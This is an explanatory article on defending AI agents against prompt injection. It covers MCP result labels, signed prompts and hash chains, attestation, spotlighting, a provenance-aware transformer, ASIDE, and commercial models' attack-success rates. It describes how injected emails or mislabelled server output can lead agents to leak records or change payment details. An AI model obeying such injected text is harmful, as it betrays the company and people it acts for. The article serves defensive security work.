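| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | It does |

A March 2026 post on the official Model Context Protocol blog concedes that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, gives examples of clients that do use them. VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before it runs any tool without a read-only hint, and Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel. (Dumbris develops a proxy that enforces policies based on these hints.)

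The hints describe a tool, not the content it returns. A mailbox tool has the same hints whether it fetches a colleague's email or a stranger's. Dumbris also points out that openWorldHint combines the risk of bringing in untrusted text with the risk of sending data out.

The hints are coarse even as descriptions of tools. A file tool that can both read and delete has to be labelled destructive, so the client may ask for confirmation every time the agent reads a file. The Specification Enhancement Proposal *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) would let the client send the intended arguments first and get hints for that particular call. SamMorrowDrums is Sam Morrow, who works on GitHub's MCP server.

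### SEP-1913 and marks on results

Morrow is also an author of SEP-1913, together with Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The proposal grew out of gaps the two companies found when they ran MCP in production. Under SEP-1913, a server could mark each result as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and attribute it to its source. If a search returned several items, the server could mark each one separately. The client would also mark its requests to indicate what kind of data the next server was receiving.

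Dumbris summarises the rules for combining marks. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no mark stays on after any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. If a session has sensitivity s, private mark p and attributions A, and a new result has s′, p′ and A′, the session afterwards has

(max(s, s′), p or p′, A ∪ A′)

This is close to the way FIDES combines labels, with the list of sources playing a role similar to the list of possible writers. In a hypothetical session, the marks might develop like this:

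| Step | Marks on the result | Marks on the session afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a supplier's web page | Low sensitivity, open-world | Low sensitivity, open-world |
| Fetch customer contacts | High sensitivity, private | High sensitivity, private, open-world |
| Read a list of public holidays | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity, private, open-world |

After the second step, the client could refuse to send anything to an outside service. The harmless third result doesn't lift that restriction, so label creep would affect these sessions as it does FIDES.

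Mozilla has put a similar rule into Firefox's code, with one flag for private data and one for untrusted input. Once a tool call has raised a flag, no later call can clear it. New flags take effect only when the software commits them, so the same flags apply to all tool calls that the model requests in parallel. That seems reasonable, because the model requests those calls before it receives any of their results.

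MCP no longer has sessions. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), the release of July 28, 2026 made each request carry its own metadata so that any copy of a server can handle it. A client that follows SEP-1913 would therefore have to store the marks itself and send them with every request. A server that handles each request in isolation can't detect whether the client has left any out.

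SEP-1913 was still a draft in March 2026, and an interest group within the Model Context Protocol project also lists it as a draft. The group's agenda includes the question of whether results should carry marks at all. The GitHub user kapil8811 has submitted a Python kit for trying out the proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with code for propagating marks, a policy engine and an example server for a medical clinic.

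A separate design by Microsoft and GitHub already works. It puts labels in MCP's existing metadata field, _meta, and clients that don't recognise the labels can ignore them. GitHub's MCP server adds labels to its results if the user turns the feature on, and the experimental version of Copilot CLI reads them and sends its own label with each call. A label can cover a whole call or a single part of it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a call to post a Teams message comes from an untrusted context, but the label on the message text marks it as trusted and lists the two people who may read it.

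Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them. Someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels and choose a policy for it. Microsoft also suggests a method that takes less work and uses the existing hints. It treats everything from an open-world tool as untrusted and everything from a tool that requires a login as private.

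### A search that returns public and private items

GitHub's work on its labels shows how easily an honest developer can get a label wrong. Suppose an employee's agent searches for reports about a bug and finds one issue in a public repository and another in a private one. Both are untrusted because users write them, but they differ in confidentiality. The server returns them together and has to give the whole result one confidentiality label.

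The first version of *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) labelled a whole search result public if it included one public repository. The tests passed because they were written to the same rule. Copilot's automatic review raised three points, none about this rule. A human reviewer then objected that anyone who reads the result must have permission to read every private repository in it. The developer reversed the rule before GitHub merged the change on May 13, 2026.

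Under the original rule, a client could have let the agent post the private issue publicly because the label was wrong, even though the client's policy check was working as designed.

A related change labelled every repository search result public on the grounds that the user could already open the repositories, but a user's access to a repository doesn't make it public. The version of GitHub's label code published on May 18, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), applies the corrected rule to both kinds of search.

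The server also has to look up whether each repository is private. In the version GitHub merged, if the lookup failed, the result had no label. This is better than guessing, provided the client treats unlabelled data as private.

GitHub uses one label per result, although SEP-1913 proposes one per item. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation, all the items enter the agent's context together, and the agent can copy any of them anywhere. Suppose a result contains a public issue and a private one. If the public issue kept its own label, software might let the agent quote it in public after the agent had read the private one, and the quotation could include private details. Separate labels become useful when the client can keep the items apart, as FIDES does with its variables.

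The documentation also differs from Microsoft's account, which describes issues in private repositories as trusted. GitHub's code labels the text of issues untrusted in all repositories, so customers' complaints from a support form would correctly be labeled untrusted. Files in private repositories count as trusted because only collaborators can change them, so a supplier's email becomes trusted text if a collaborator saves it there. Logs from automated workflows are untrusted even in private repositories, since they can repeat text from almost anywhere.

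### Servers that label their own output

The main objection is that the server writes the labels. A malicious server can mark a stranger's instructions as trusted, just as it can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this when Basil Hosmer of Anthropic first proposed the hints, and asked how a client could use information it can't trust. Hosmer replied that clients should completely ignore hints from untrusted servers. The specification is less strict. It requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

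SEP-1913 has the same weakness, though it arguably matters less for the many servers that are already trusted. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, which can contain information the client couldn't work out by itself, such as which rows of a spreadsheet came from a public form. However, according to the MCP blog post, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. A server that somebody recently found online would then have as much authority as the company's own.

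A client could accept any label that adds a restriction, but accept labels that remove one only from servers it trusts. A malicious server that marks its output as untrusted would then only make the client more careful, although it could annoy the user with unnecessary prompts. If that server marks its output as trusted, the client can ignore the label and keep its cautious default.

This doesn't help if a trusted server's operator is careless or badly informed. In PromptArmor's sales workflow, Zapier's server would have had to label the form responses. Zapier may have known only that the company had authorised access to the spreadsheet, not that a form filled it. The company knew about the form, so a gateway under its control would be a better place to assign that label.

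The MCP blog post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. It recommends that clients rely on network controls, sandboxes and similar measures for actual guarantees. A label can trigger those controls, but they can stay off if the label is missing or false.

### Signed prompts

A proxy between the server and the client could change an accurate label by editing the metadata, and a client that receives a label through several companies may not know which of them set it. In February 2026, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposed adding signatures to what agents pass along.

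An "authenticated prompt" contains the prompt's text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from and a policy, all of which the agent signs together. When a user asks an agent to analyse quarterly sales, the agent might derive a second prompt to search a particular report and a third to extract figures. Each derived prompt includes the text and signature of its parent and of the user's original request, so it stays about the same size however long the chain gets. Anyone verifying every link also needs the prompts in between.

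The policy lists allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints such as read-only access. A derived prompt gets

A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

and the strictest of the constraints. If the sales request denies access to credentials, every prompt derived from it does too, whatever a hostile document persuades the model to ask for. Before a tool runs, separate software checks the signature and the policy, and it refuses the call if either check fails.

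Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about this scheme:

- A derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent.
- A resource that one prompt denies stays denied in all its descendants.
- The number of derivations has a fixed limit.
- No sequence of tools can reach a resource that the original request denied.

The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the rules. An intersection can't add a permission, a union can't remove a denial, and the software rejects any prompt beyond the limit. The results hold only if every tool call goes through the checks. Rajagopalan and Rao also assume that attackers can't break the signatures or hashes, compromise the registry of agents' keys, or alter what the model provider returns.

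The theorems also don't establish that the policy is right. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this ("garbage in, garbage out") and add that their method doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. PromptArmor's email agent, for example, had permission to read the customer records it received and to email people outside the company. Its harmful prompt could have carried a valid chain of signatures back to the company's own workflow, and the email would have complied with the policy.

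### A chain of hashes over an agent's records

The second part of the proposal, "authenticated context", protects the agent's stored state, including its conversation history and intermediate results. Each stored state belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else can update it. After every operation, the software computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the request, and the result:

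Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature ‖ result)

The symbol ‖ means that the values are joined together. In this example, an agent handles an invoice and stores three results, and somebody later changes the account number in the second. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored result | Original hash | Recomputed hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The supplier sent invoice 88 | 3e9a | 3e9a |
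| 2 | Its account number ends in 4417 (changed to 9052) | b70c | 51d2 |
| 3 | Payment is due on Friday | 08f5 | c6e1 |

A checker recomputes the hashes in order. The first matches but the second doesn't, so the change must affect entry 2. The attacker could replace b70c with 51d2 to make entry 2 look right. Entry 3 would then fail, even though its text is unchanged, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash.

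An attacker who can rewrite the whole store could also replace every later hash, and the hash check would then miss the change unless the checker keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the tool signs each result, so the altered account number would fail the signature check too.

Each request includes the current sequence number, which rises after every operation, so the software rejects an old request if somebody replays it.

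The chain protects a result only after the software records it. If the supplier's email already contained a fraudster's account number, the software would add that number to the chain, and every later check would pass.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The paper includes representative attacks but not the number tested, and leaves the full evaluation to appendices. They also credit cryptography with stopping "semantic drift", in which an agent gradually departs from the user's request, but that defence depends on a model that compares each prompt with the original, and elsewhere they class it as advisory. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system extends the company's platform for securing agents. The hash chain and policy rules are standard, sound techniques, but an independent test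 is needed to show how many real attacks they stop.

### Signed clearances and tool-call records

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses signatures to decide which servers an agent may use. An MCP server publishes a small signed file at a standard address. The file identifies the server and gives the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the client fetches the file and verifies the signature against a list of keys fixed at startup. This goes further than an ordinary web certificate, which shows only that the client has reached the right domain, because an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

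The client also keeps a list of permitted tools, so admitting a server doesn't admit all its tools. An agent could search a mailbox and draft replies, for example, while the client refused a call to delete every message. Metere built the system to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server. That server doesn't publish a clearance file, so the protection there comes mainly from the company's own settings and the tool list. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships one version of the system that only warns and another that blocks.

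A clearance would help a client decide whether to believe a server's labels, because it establishes whose labels they are. But Metere states that the system doesn't check the content that passes through an approved connection, so an approved mail server would still deliver an email like EchoLeak's.

Signed records of tool calls are meant to let people check what an agent did without relying on its operator's logs. Siddique describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that checks each call against a policy and adds the decision to a signed record. It can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor signs an attestation of the loaded code and policy, which an outsider can verify using the chip maker's public keys.

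Siddique notes that the attestation doesn't show that the policy was good, and that it can be trusted only if the attacker has no physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that costs less than $1,000. The record also covers only the gateway. It can show that an agent called a search tool and that the policy allowed the call, but not that the server returned an honest result. cMCP is a developer preview, and a later phase is planned to cover the server's response.

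### Content Credentials on files

Content Credentials attach a signed record of origin to a file, usually an image, video or document. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Rajagopalan and Rao note that Google, OpenAI and Adobe adopted version 2.1 in 2024. The record, called a manifest, contains statements about the file's creation or editing, such as the program used, and a hash that ties those statements to the content. The program or company that produced the file signs the manifest. An editor can add a new manifest that refers to the previous one, which gives the file a history.

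A signed manifest works best for content that stays in one file. Plain text has no metadata section, so its manifest has to be sent separately or embedded in the text as invisible characters. Neither is likely to survive an automation chain. If an employee copies a paragraph from a signed document into a shared page, the manifest stays with the document. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format usually loses the manifest too, and many websites remove metadata from the files people upload.

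An agent normally receives text that a converter extracted from a PDF, not the PDF itself. Unless the converter checks the manifest and attests to the result, the agent's software can't distinguish a document that lost its credentials from one that never had any.

Rajagopalan and Rao object that C2PA identifies where a model's output came from but doesn't protect its input. Software could also check manifests on input, but a valid manifest, like a valid signature on an email, wouldn't make the content safe to act on.

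### Whom to believe about what

In Metere's system, the list of trusted keys also records the highest level each key is approved for. If a key approved only for internal data is used to sign a clearance for restricted data, the client rejects the clearance even though the signature is genuine, because the signature only proves who signed it.

Claims about origin need a similar list, but no standard can specify its entries because the right ones depend on the company and the task. The 12-person company might rely on GitHub's server to confirm whether a repository is private, and on its supplier's mail server to confirm whether an email came from the supplier's domain. It shouldn't rely on either server to authorize an agent to change the bank account on an invoice.

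## Marking the source of text inside the model

Once a company has a label it trusts, it can use the label in two ways. FIDES has software outside the model check the label before a tool runs. This check can stop a payment even if the model tries to make it, but a stranger's text can still mislead the model into writing a false summary. Researchers have therefore also tried to make the model itself process text differently according to its source. This is meant to make the model less likely to follow the stranger's instructions, though it doesn't forbid any action.

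### Markers and ranks

The simplest method is to mark untrusted passages in the prompt. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described three ways to do this, which they called "spotlighting". Software can put delimiters around the passage, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole passage. The developer then explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey marked text. Like role tags, these marks work only if the model treats the marked text as intended.

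*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested two kinds of delimiter on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model. Ordinary delimiters cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set of attacks, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Unpredictable random markers cut the rate on the second set to 12.1%, but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on a set of maths problems. The tests cover only the simplest form of spotlighting, since the researchers didn't mark every word or encode the text.

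Also in 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a way of training models to rank the roles in their context and ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. But a text's style can lead the model to assign it the wrong rank, as Ye and colleagues' probe showed.

### Adding origin to the network

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model needs a separate signal for where text came from, so that it doesn't have to infer this from the wording. In their provenance-aware transformer, every token has a number from 0 to 3, called a ring, which the surrounding software assigns before the model runs.

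| Ring | Source | Example for an office agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer or operator | Standing instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | The agent's previous reply |
| 2 | The user, and other content the operator permits | The office manager's request |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | An email from a stranger |

The ring enters the network in two places. The first is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token. If token i is the word tᵢ from ring rᵢ, the network starts with

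xᵢ = E(tᵢ) + α · O(rᵢ)

where E is the usual embedding of the word, O is a learned embedding of the ring, and α sets the strength of the origin signal. The same word therefore looks slightly different to the network depending on who supplied it. The network rescales its numbers at each layer, which could drown out a weak signal, so α starts at 0.1 and can change during training.

The second place is attention, the step in which the network decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Normally it computes a score from the content of the two tokens. Zhang and colleagues add a number that depends only on their rings:

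score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, d is the length of those lists, and B is a table of 16 learned numbers that applies at every layer. Most entries start at zero, but the entries for the model's own tokens attending to Ring 3 and for the user's tokens attending to Ring 3 start at a large negative value, −δ. The entry for the user's tokens starts there because outside text could otherwise reach the answer indirectly, through those tokens.

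The network exponentiates the scores to turn them into shares of attention, so subtracting δ from a token's score multiplies its weight by e^(−δ). If an untrusted passage would normally receive half of the attention, an illustrative δ of 5 reduces its share to about 0.7%. The share never reaches zero, so the researchers' term "defense guarantee" is too strong.

### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues added these parts to four existing open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters, and trained each in two stages. The first stage used 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, exam questions, maths and code to adapt the models to the new signals. The second used 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contained an injected instruction. For each of these, the researchers had Claude write a short document and a correct answer to a task about it. They then inserted a hostile instruction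 at a random point in the document and trained the model to give the same answer anyway.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B. SecAlign is an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections.

| Defence | Similar to the training examples | Classification, PI-Attack | Classification, DataSentinel | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
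| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training data, no origin signal | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-aware | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training alone did most of the work on this model. The origin signal mattered more for Mistral-7B, where it reduced successful attacks on the PI-Attack set from 17.8% to 0.03%. It also held up against two automated attacks that used full access to LLaMA's weights to search for effective wording. These succeeded about half the time against the original model, but only 1.44% and 1.56% of the time against the provenance-aware one. (The paper's text gives 0.87% for the second attack.)

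Claude Sonnet 5 judged ordinary performance by comparing each model's answers to 805 requests with the original model's. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. The provenance-aware versions scored 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 49.5% for the tiny SmolLM2-360M, 48.8% for LLaMA and 42.7% for Mistral, so only Mistral clearly got worse. However, LLaMA scored 58.1% after the same training without the origin signal, which suggests that the signal made its answers somewhat worse. Skipping the first training stage barely changed security but cut LLaMA's score to 28.7%.

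The attention table was essential. When the researchers set all its entries to zero in the trained models, attacks on LLaMA's familiar examples succeeded 72.0% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The ring embeddings were still in place, so the models hadn't learned to read a hostile instruction and ignore it. They probably never had to, because the attention table had hidden those instructions throughout the second stage.

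A bigger problem with the experiment is that the training examples put only the injected instruction in Ring 3 and left the document around it in Ring 2. To label text this way, the software had to identify exactly which words were hostile. It could then delete them before the model ran, which would stop the attacks without any new architecture. Real software may detect that an email came from outside, but it can't identify which sentence is the attack, so it would have to put the whole email in Ring 3.

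### Reading without obeying

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses useful outside text along with the attacks. If the office manager asks when the movers arrive, the answer may be in the removal firm's email, but with the whole email in Ring 3, the model could hardly use the date. The test didn't measure this loss because its 805 requests were general, not questions about untrusted documents. The researchers suggest using more rings, with milder suppression for sources of mixed trust and a separate detector for suspicious passages.

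*ASIDE* (2025) describes a way to mark outside text while keeping it readable to the model. Whoever runs the model divides the input into instructions and data. An email service, for example, would mark all emails as data. ASIDE then rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees before the network processes it. In two dimensions, this turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original, since their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The network therefore receives a different version of each word depending on whether it appears in instructions or data. The rotation loses no information, so the network can still learn what the data version means.

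In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, the researchers trained versions with eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. Separation was best at 90 degrees. Of the instructions that this version obeyed when they appeared as instructions, it ignored 71.4% when they appeared in data, so it still obeyed more than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues had a much lower failure rate on attacks from the same benchmark, but the comparison isn't fair because they trained on similar examples and labelled the hostile words individually.

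ASIDE is still closer to what an office agent needs. The agent's software only has to identify an email as data, and the agent can use the email as evidence while ignoring any instructions in it. With FIDES, the run becomes untrusted once the main model reads an outside email. A model that reliably separated instructions from data could read many such emails and keep working.

Some sentences, such as "Please use our new account from now on", are both instructions and evidence of what the sender wants. An agent should be able to report this request to the office manager without changing the account. Marking the removal firm's email as data won't correct a wrong date in it.

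### A forwarded email with the wrong label

Both designs depend on labels from the surrounding software. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't influence those labels and that the application can already identify the source of each stretch of text. The application can usually identify which tool returned the text, but it may not be able to identify who wrote it.

Suppose a supplier emails someone at the 12-person company, who forwards the email with the added line "Can you deal with this?" The agent fetches the message with the company's own mailbox tool. The supplier's text is now part of the colleague's message, so the software needs a way to label each person's words.

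| Label | Provenance-aware transformer | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trusted, because an internal tool delivered it | The supplier's text gets no suppression | The model processes the supplier's text as instructions |
| All untrusted, because it contains outside text | The model barely sees either part | The model can read both parts, but treats the colleague's request as data too |
| The colleague's line trusted, the supplier's text untrusted | The model sees the request but hardly any of the email it refers to | The model can follow the request and read the email as data |

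The first choice is the easiest to make by accident. If the company has listed its mailbox as an internal source, the supplier's text goes into Ring 2 and the attention table doesn't restrict it. The attacker doesn't need clever wording, because the origin signal is already wrong. The attacks that used LLaMA's weights didn't test this, because the labels in those tests were correct.

Only the last choice with ASIDE gives the colleague what they want, and it requires the software to find the boundary between the colleague's line and the supplier's text. Mail programs usually insert a divider when someone forwards a message, but people also paste sentences from the original above the divider. The software would then give the supplier's words the colleague's authority.

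The rings have a similar problem with summaries. Everything the model writes goes into Ring 1, including a summary of an outsider's email. FIDES would give the summary the email's untrusted label, but the published ring rule doesn't. If a second agent received the summary as permitted content, its model would have no signal that an outsider had influenced the summary.

### How well commercial models resist

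A company that uses a commercial model through its developer's service can't rotate embeddings or change the attention scores, so it depends on the developer's training, which has improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October 7, covers prompt injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

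OpenAI's earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap. TechRepublic reports that the direct attacks in those tests were users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. The models therefore seem to have learned to rank the developer above the user much better than they have learned to treat tool results as mere information. Part of the gap may also be due to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of attacks.

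Anthropic's figures have also improved from one model to the next. In the benchmark results that Schneier quotes, a single indirect attack succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. With fifteen attempts, the rate against Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, more than twice the rate against Opus 5. The rate against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, was 16.5%.

The setting can matter more than the model, so a result from one setting could mislead developers about another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

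The choice of attacker matters too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* noted that the commonly used tests had become too easy to reveal further progress in the company's latest models. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks. TechRepublic adds that the resulting percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

### Why zero attacks is not a guarantee

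A success rate is an average over the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a real attacker can keep looking for one that works. Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for the DataSentinel set imply that it contained 58 attacks, and none succeeded against the provenance-aware models. If p is the true success rate and the attacks are a random sample, the chance of seeing no successes is

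(1 − p)⁵⁸

This is still about 5% when p = 5%, so the result can't rule out a success rate of nearly one in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose at random, and they may find wording unlike anything in the sample.

A rule in ordinary software gives a different kind of assurance. If it blocks every payment from an untrusted context, it does so whatever the wording, including wordings nobody has thought of, as long as the label is right, the code works and every payment goes through the check.

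But the rule can't help the agent understand an email, and it doesn't prevent a misleading answer that never leads to a tool call. The company could have a model with good internal separation read the supplier's email and explain what the supplier wants, and the payment tool could still refuse any account number that isn't already in the company's records.
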